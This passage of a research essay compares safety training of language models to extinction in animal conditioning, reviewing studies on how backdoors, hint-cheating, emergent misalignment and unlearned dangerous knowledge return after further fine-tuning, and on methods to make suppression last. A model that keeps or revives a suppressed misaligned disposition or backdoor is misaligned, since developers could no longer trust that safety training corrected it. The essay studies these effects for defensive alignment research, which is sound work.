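So models with matching scores can still differ internally, which elasticity alone does not predict. But the comparison model had not been through stage 2 either. In the harmful-advice experiment, stage 2 used correct advice, which probably shares much of the harmful advice's vocabulary and style. This training alone might therefore have made the harmful answers somewhat more probable. The harmful-advice figures would fit this explanation, since they do not rise steadily with more stage 1 training. The steady rise for safe answers is better evidence of a lasting trace.

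### Good behaviour returns quickly too

Huang and colleagues found that harmful training quickly reversed safe behaviour and that harmless training quickly reversed misaligned behaviour. Models that had learned and then lost the habit of giving either safe answers or harmful advice relearned it faster the longer they had practised it. The formula is also symmetrical, because swapping the labels "aligned" and "not aligned" changes only the sign of the result. People who compare safety training to extinction usually describe only one direction, in which misbehaviour survives and good behaviour hides it.

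If fast relearning showed that a misaligned disposition had survived safety training, it would also show that a safe disposition can survive harmful training. It cannot show which disposition is the model's real character. This is partly good news for developers, since a model that has lost its safety training may need little retraining to restore it.

The speed of these reversals can depend on superficial features of the data, such as the length of the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, forty safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it remained aligned through the second round of risky advice. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round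 of risky advice misaligned the model.

The training method also affects the results. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, restored safety best in most cases but made the models less useful. A difference in how quickly a model learns to misbehave the first and second time is therefore hard to interpret unless both rounds of training use the same data and method.

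### Text that revives unlearned facts

In research on unlearning, retraining can act more like a reminder, because a model can recover facts after training on text that does not contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel but reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In another case, training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's unlearned knowledge of business.

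The same paper found that similar sentence structure matters more than a related subject in making text an effective reminder. The experimenters made a model that had learned about 200 invented authors unlearn ten of them. They then trained it either on other facts about those ten or on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same form. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the related facts did not bring back any of the forgotten names, but training on the similar questions soon did.

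Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answer, "The full name of the author is", and affected the names much less. When the experimenters supplied this opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on the similar questions restored the opening, and the names came back with it.

This could also help explain why, in that study, models trained to say they did not know, or to prefer a refusal, recovered the facts more easily than unlearned models did. A refusal changes how the answer begins and may leave the rest in place. Another possible reason is that refusals tend to be alike, and Huang and colleagues found that narrow training is easier to reverse.

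These results are not quite reinstatement, because the similar questions came with answers and so resembled the original training. In one of the paper's comparisons, meaningless filler text led to about as much recovery as text about Harry Potter did. The filler is very unlikely to have cued anything specific, so some of the recovery may have come from repairing general damage caused by unlearning.

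Xu and colleagues found that retraining a model on the forgotten material restored it faster than retraining on related or unrelated material did. In one test, 100 successive rounds of unlearning reduced a model's accuracy on the target material from 78.9% to 3.6%, and retraining on that material raised it to 81.2%. This is above the original score, so the retraining must have taught the model something new as well as uncovering what it already had.

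When the unlearning steps were six times as large, accuracy fell close to zero with several methods, and retraining barely improved it. But these models had also lost nearly all their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep. Slow relearning can therefore result from general damage to the model rather than from erasing the fact.

### What fast relearning proves

A model might relearn misbehaviour quickly for reasons other than a surviving disposition. A capable model may learn almost any simple behaviour in a few training steps. The behaviour may also depend on features from pretraining, such as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, which exist whether or not the model has ever misbehaved. Or the model may still be familiar with the form of the training data after losing the disposition that the data produced.

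The necessary control is a model that never had the behaviour but has otherwise had the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, this would mean training a new model without them, which Xu and colleagues say is too expensive. Experimenters who implant a disposition can avoid that expense because they still have the model from before they implanted it. They can give that model the safety training alone, then see how fast it learns to misbehave.

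*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers removed backdoors from models by several standard methods, then retrained the models on some examples containing the trigger. The backdoors returned. The same retraining had little effect on a model that had never had a backdoor, or on models whose safety training had paired the real trigger with correct answers. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors may have survived partly because the standard methods left out the real trigger.

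The savings can be small when measured against a suitable control. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that learned German and then switched to another language, like a child adopted abroad. It later relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German. To check whether any earlier language would have helped as much, the experimenters also trained a model that had started with a third language. The German model needed 12.8% fewer steps than that one, so most of its advantage came from German in particular. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced the German model's earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned German, which suggests that the trace was stored in those layers.

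A difference in relearning speed can be ambiguous even when it is well controlled. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model relearned forgotten facts faster than it learned comparable new ones. But it had already practised answering the questions about the forgotten facts, which might have helped it learn any answer to them. The experimenters therefore included questions for which the model had first learned a wrong answer. The model still relearned the forgotten facts faster than it learned the correct answers to these questions, though the earlier wrong answers may have slowed it a little and so exaggerated the difference.

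The same controls would help with emergent misalignment. An experimenter could train one model on insecure code, a second on bad medical advice and a third on neither, give all three the same safety training, and then train them all on insecure code. If the first two learned equally fast, and faster than the third, a general readiness to misbehave would have survived the safety training. If only the first learned faster than the third, the surviving trace would be specific to insecure code.

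Huang and colleagues compared models of the same kind that had longer or shorter stage 1 training, so general capability and an easy task cannot explain why the models relearned at different speeds. But models with a longer stage 1 also had more practice with the form of the data, and they may have needed a different amount of stage 2 training to reach the matching score. The results show that earlier training leaves a usable trace, but they do not establish that the trace is a disposition.

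### Resurgence

Resurgence has no properly tested counterpart in language models. The closest case is the backdoor that came back when researchers taught their pirate-speaking models to talk normally again. But they trained the models to give up the pirate style, whereas in a resurgence experiment the replacement behaviour merely stops being rewarded.

A more faithful test would use reinforcement learning throughout. The experimenter would reward a misbehaviour, then penalise it while rewarding a specific replacement, such as a polite refusal, and finally penalise both. Misbehaviour could increase in the last stage simply because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, misbehaves 6% of the time and does something else 4% of the time. If training reduces refusals to 50% and the other answers keep their relative odds, misbehaviour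 rises to 30% even though nothing has specifically revived it. The experimenter would have to show that misbehaviour grew by a larger factor than the other alternatives to refusal, and that it did so only in models that had once been rewarded for it.

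## Whether more or different training turns suppression into erasure

Therapists want extinction to last, so psychologists have tried many ways to make it do so. An experimenter can carry out extinction in several places, withdraw the outcome gradually, remind the animal of extinction at the test, or continue extinction for much longer. Each method suggests a change to safety training.

### Extinction in several contexts

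If an animal ties extinction learning to one place, extinction in several places should make it harder for fear to return. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an ABC experiment in which a group that had extinction in three contexts showed less fear when tested somewhere new than a group that had it in one. In *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* (2026), mice that moved between contexts froze less by the third extinction session than mice that stayed in one, though this shows that extinction worked better, not that it lasted longer. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* reports the same benefit in a neural network model, which showed less renewal after extinction in four contexts than after the same amount in one. Other animal experiments have not always found a benefit.

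In the closest test in language models, Mai and Kaczér found that good examples set in the context of the bad data reduced conditional misalignment. But their models saw good and bad examples together, so the method limited a disposition as it formed. To test whether the method also helps remove an established disposition, an experimenter could first train the misbehaviour and then train on a fixed number of good examples, either all in conversation or spread over conversation, code and agent tasks. The experimenter would then test the models in a format that appeared in none of the training.

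### Gradual extinction

According to latent-cause theory, when shocks stop abruptly, a rat infers a new cause and leaves its old learning unchanged. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tried to avoid this by phasing the shocks out. Their rats first heard three tones paired with shock. The next day, every rat heard 24 tones. The standard group got no shocks, while the gradual group got them with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. A third group got the same number of shocks, but closer and closer together (tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15). No group got shocks with the last nine tones.

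One experiment tested for spontaneous recovery after 30 days. The other gave the rats two shocks without a tone and tested for reinstatement a day later. The table shows how much of the tone the rats spent freezing at the end of extinction and at the test.

| Group | Spontaneous recovery | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
| Gradual | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Reverse | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

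The reinstatement result is striking, and the reverse group shows that the number of shocks cannot explain it. The evidence on spontaneous recovery is weaker. The gradual group froze only six points less than the standard group at the test. It had also frozen slightly more at the end of extinction, which exaggerates the difference in recovery. In *Corrigendum* (2021), Gershman, Jones and colleagues removed one rat that had no data from the 30-day test and reported that fear had risen the day after extinction in the gradual and reverse groups, but not in the standard group.

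Kennedy and colleagues got similar results by making the shocks weaker instead of rarer. The current fell from 0.8 milliamps during acquisition to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days before the shocks stopped. In one experiment, these rats showed less spontaneous recovery than rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. In the next experiment, the difference in spontaneous recovery was not significant, but the gradual group showed less reinstatement. Each group had only eight rats. An older experiment with rabbits, which Gershman and colleagues cite, also weakened the outcome gradually, but the response still recovered between sessions.

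The results in people are less encouraging. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people using blasts of air instead of shocks. In the reinstatement test, the gradual group startled less at the picture that had signalled the blasts. But Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, point out that this difference was already present at the end of extinction. They also cite three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with a total of 339 people, that found no benefit. Wang and colleagues themselves tested 108 people on the same schedules as the rats, but the result was inconclusive because the occasional shocks kept the gradual and reverse groups from losing their fear during extinction.

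A related method occasionally presents the outcome throughout extinction. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Bouton's group in which food followed a quarter of the signals for the first eight days of extinction, and fewer after that. These animals later relearned the response more slowly than animals that had ordinary extinction. Bouton thinks this was because they no longer took one pairing as a sign of more to come.

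The counterpart in a language model would be safety training that includes some bad examples and gradually reduces their share. This could easily backfire, because in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a constant 5% share of insecure code was enough to make models misbehave when the prompt resembled that code. The format of a request showed the model which kind of answer to give. Gershman's rats had no such clue, because the tone and the chamber were the same whether or not a shock came. A fair test would therefore use the same format for good and bad examples and end with only good ones. Even then, the method might not work the way it does in rats, because ordinary training has no step that determines whether to update an old memory or start a new one.

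### Reminders of extinction

Brooks found that a signal from the extinction sessions, presented again just before the test, reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal. The signal helps the animal retrieve what it learned in extinction, so it makes suppression more reliable without erasing the original learning. A different method gives a reminder of the original learning before extinction, but *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of later human studies found that this helped.

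A developer could include a fixed instruction in every safety training example and keep it in the system prompt after release. Experiments with inoculation prompts suggest this might work, since models learned to misbehave but rarely did so without a particular instruction. But the good behaviour could come to depend on the fixed instruction, and anyone able to edit the system prompt could then delete that instruction.

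### Much longer extinction

Extending extinction has had mixed results. When rats underwent acquisition and extinction in the same chamber, fear returned in a different chamber after 72 extinction trials but not after 112. When extinction took place in a different chamber from acquisition, fear returned in the original chamber however long extinction had lasted. Miller, Denniston and Chang (2003) reported in *Massive extinction treatment attenuates the renewal effect* that a very large number of extinction trials weakened renewal.

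Longer extinction also changes relearning, but in a misleading way. Leung, Bailey and colleagues (2007), in *Rapid reacquisition of fear to a completely extinguished context*, extinguished rats' fear of a chamber and then shocked them there again. When they did this as soon as the fear had gone, the rats relearned it quickly. After massive extinction, the new shocks produced less fear at first, but the fear grew stronger over a long interval before the test. An experimenter who tested only soon after the new shocks could have concluded that the extra extinction had erased some of the original learning.

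The equivalent for a model is to continue safety training long after the misbehaviour has disappeared. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives the most detailed evidence on what effect this would have.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

The main experiments trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which a rule replaces with a pair of symbols. Further rules replace each of those with another pair, giving 16 symbols after four rounds. In the main version, every symbol has six interchangeable rules in each round. Once a network had learned the grammar, the experimenters fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. They never penalised the other three, which no longer appeared in the training data.

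At first, about half of the rules the network used in its own sequences were deleted ones. This share soon fell almost to zero, beginning with the rules for the last round. To test whether the network retained the deleted rules, the experimenters replaced one permitted rule in a sequence with a deleted equivalent and compared the network's internal activity for the two versions. The activity stayed nearly identical long after the network had stopped producing deleted rules. The network could also still read sequences containing them and predict what came next. It lost these abilities only after orders of magnitude more training.

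The two changes depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step:

time to suppression ∝ 1/η

time to loss of the internal representation ∝ 1/η²

The proposed explanation is that suppression comes from steps that all push the weights in the same direction, while the later loss comes from random variation between batches of training data. With the optimizer used here, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. After t steps, the weight has moved about ηt if the direction is constant, but only about η√t if the direction is random, because most of the movement cancels out. Moving a weight by 100 times the size of one step therefore takes about 100 steps in a constant direction but about 10,000 in random directions. If the learning rate is tripled, moving the weight the same distance takes about 33 steps in a constant direction and about 1,100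 in random directions.

Experiments with three learning rates matched both laws. The experimenters then changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. The share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the internal representations disappeared on the same schedule as before. They disappeared because the weights drifted and nothing in the new data kept the old rules in place, not because suppression continued.

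Two common ways of restricting the weights changed how quickly the loss happened but did not affect suppression. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed the loss, and a strong enough pull prevented it. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, could make it happen sooner.

The experimenters also retrained one network on the full grammar, starting from different points in its fine-tuning. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took. When retraining started after suppression but before loss, the network relearned the rules for the first three rounds much faster than an untrained network learned them. At the latest starting point, it relearned only the first-round rules faster than an untrained network, and all the others more slowly. Some of the slowing began while the representations were still intact, because fine-tuning had made the deleted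 rules less and less probable and relearning had to reverse that. As in Leung's rats, slower relearning can therefore reflect stronger suppression rather than erasure.

The network rarely produced the deleted rules even when its input contained them. The experimenters gave it the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, in which about half of the rules were deleted ones, and let it write the rest. Almost every rule within the second half was permitted, but the rule joining the two halves was a deleted one in a few percent of cases, even when a permitted rule would have fitted. The network had not forgotten the deleted rules, since it could process them well enough to continue the sequence correctly. This counts against the idea that a surviving representation will produce renewal whenever the prompt resembles the original training.

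The same pattern appeared in a model with 34 million weights that learned from documents mixing English and French sentences. When the experimenters fine-tuned it on English alone, it had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French started to break down only after about that point. A model fine-tuned for 100 steps recovered French almost immediately when French returned to its training. A model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps or more took about as long to relearn French as a model that had learned only English took to learn it. Results with English and Turkish were similar. In two larger models for writing code, which the experimenters fine-tuned to use one formatting style, these two stages were distinct only in some cases.

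These results suggest that training can first suppress a behaviour and later erase its basis. But the fine-tuning only narrowed what the network had learned to produce, whereas safety training usually teaches new answers to the same requests. The experiments also did not use reinforcement learning.

### Several inhibitors

Some researchers try to make the suppression harder to undo. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) note that retraining a model on some unlearned facts brings back the others. They propose that unlearning creates one inhibitor for all the facts, so removing it for a few removes it for the rest.

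Their method splits the facts into groups and unlearns them in stages, creating a separate inhibitor at each stage. With three groups, the model first unlearns A while being trained to retain B and C, then unlearns A and B while being trained to retain C, and finally unlearns all three. Relearning B should remove the inhibitors from the last two stages, which both cover B, but leave the first, which covers only A.

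They first tested layered unlearning with two groups, A and B, in a simple classifier that had learned to recognise clusters of points. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, it raised accuracy on A to only 30%. Layering made no difference in the other direction, where retraining on A restored accuracy on B almost completely. This fits the proposed explanation, in which every inhibitor that covers B also covers A. But in a one-layer transformer, layering gave some protection in both directions, so the inhibitors do not always form as that explanation predicts.

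Qian and colleagues also applied the method to Zephyr, a language model with seven billion weights, using multiple-choice questions that included some on dangerous knowledge. Layering again reduced how much the model recovered, mainly when they retrained it on the groups it had unlearned later. Layering gave much less protection when they retrained the model on ordinary text about the subject instead of questions. When they retrained on later groups and tested earlier ones, ordinary text restored ten percentage points more accuracy than questions did.

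Layering therefore adds suppression but leaves the facts in the model. It also requires material that can be divided into groups. A list of facts is easy to divide, but it is unclear how to divide a general tendency to harm users.

### Learning to recover from a bad start

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, compares several kinds of safety training on two familiar model organisms, one that cheats when it sees a hint and one trained on insecure code. The paper appears to be another version of *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, so the two are not independent evidence.

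One kind of training used examples of good answers. Another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A third used PEARL, a variant of GRPO developed by He and colleagues. They saved misaligned answers from the model organism, cut them off at random points, and had the model continue from there as well as from the usual starting point. Only the continuation affected the reward. The model therefore practised recovering from a bad beginning, which it would rarely do in ordinary training once it had learned to begin well. This is a little like extinction in several contexts, if the context includes what the model has already written.

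They then tried to bring the misbehaviour back in two ways. The first was to train the models on 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to the misbehaviour. The table shows how often a hint made the models switch from a right answer to a wrong one, before and after this training.

| Safety training | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 6.0% → 11.5% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| GRPO | 6.3% → 12.7% | 79.1% → 4.9% |
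| PEARL | 1.7% → 3.8% | 1.4% → 3.8% |

The 79.1% reflects a failure of the safety training itself, because GRPO had made Qwen almost unable to correctly answer questions with hints. PEARL produced the lowest rates before and after. But its rate more than doubled in both models, while the rate after training on good examples nearly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B and barely changed in Qwen. PEARL's lower final rates therefore come from stronger initial suppression and are not clear evidence that this suppression lasts longer.

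The second test resumed the original bad training, with up to 2,000 examples of cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL held up best against this training, but in Qwen, the model trained on good examples held up better than PEARL when the number of cheating examples was larger.

The differences were much clearer for the GPT-OSS-20B model trained on insecure code, which originally gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Training on good examples reduced the rate to 3.6%, but retraining on insecure code raised it to 9.6% after 500 examples and 17.4% after 6,000. Misalignment returned far more slowly in the models that had a short round of good examples followed by reinforcement learning. With GRPO, the rate stayed below 1% up to 6,000 examples and reached 3.2% at 18,000. With PEARL, it stayed at or near zero throughout.

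The PEARL model was trained on three times as many bad examples as the original dataset contains, yet it did not become misaligned again. If safety training had only returned the model to its original state, insecure code should have misaligned it about as easily as before. PEARL must therefore have added some resistance. This resistance is useful to a developer, but because of it, the slow return of misalignment does not show whether the original disposition was gone. The rates also come from eight standard questions, so they provide little evidence about conditional misalignment.

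### Refusals that sound alike

The wording of good answers may also affect how long safety training lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary ones. Half of Llama 3's answers to the harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening for answers to ordinary requests appeared about 1% of the time.

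They suspected that a model learns such a refusal as a habit with little connection to the request. To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a response explaining what was wrong with the particular request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The fixed sentences also produced gradients on the model's output weights more than seven times as large as those from the specific responses.

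Zhang and colleagues then continued training several models on harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers from two of the models before and after this training.

| Safety answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped refusals | 49% → 75% | 24% → 87% |
| Responses specific to the request | 29% → 59% | 11% → 70% |

The specific responses worked better in both measurements, but they did not reliably slow the rise in harmful answers. In Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose by about 30 percentage points with specific responses and 26 with stereotyped refusals. In Mistral, it rose by about 60 points with specific responses and 63 with stereotyped refusals. The benefit was clearer in a third comparison, where the rise was 26 points with specific responses and 38 with stereotyped refusals. Stereotyped refusals are easy to overwrite, as Huang, Chen and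 Dong also found in their study of rebound, but varied refusals can be nearly as easy to overwrite.

### What erasure would cost

Random drift caused the loss in the grammar experiments. It removed only the deleted rules because the data still contained the others, and it cannot target harmful behaviour. No safety dataset covers everything a language model can do, so training long enough to erase a disposition this way would also threaten any useful ability that the data left out.

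De la Fuente and Conmy found that Qwen3-32B became worse at difficult science questions after safety training on answers written by Claude. Mixing in ordinary questions with Qwen's own answers from the start prevented most of this damage, and the safety training still worked. When they added this material only afterwards, Qwen's science score recovered but its good behaviour eroded. However, a method that protects what a model already knows may also protect an unwanted disposition. In the grammar experiments, a strong pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the deleted rules along with everything else.

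Some attempts at removal damage the model much sooner. He and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Qwen3-4B's cheating answers less likely, and hints then changed its answers only 0.3% of the time. But the model also answered only 0.3% of the hinted questions correctly. Hints rarely changed its answers because those answers had become incoherent, not because it had learned to ignore the hints.

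Even a perfectly selective method can't erase a disposition cleanly unless it is separate from the abilities the developer wants to keep. The bilingual model eventually lost its knowledge of French along with the habit of writing it. A developer who wanted a model to answer in English but still understand French would have to stop before that point and accept suppression. Emergent misalignment presents the same difficulty, because GPT-4o seems to use the same features to misbehave and to portray villains in fiction.

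The planted part of a behaviour can be hard to separate from the rest, as in the model that cheats on hints. GPT-OSS-20B already followed wrong hints about 26% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat. If safety training had only erased what the model learned from the cheating examples, the rate should have returned to that level, but good examples and PEARL both reduced it much further. At least some of the improvement must therefore come from new learning that counteracts a tendency the model already had. Later training could weaken that new learning even if the planted habit were completely gone.
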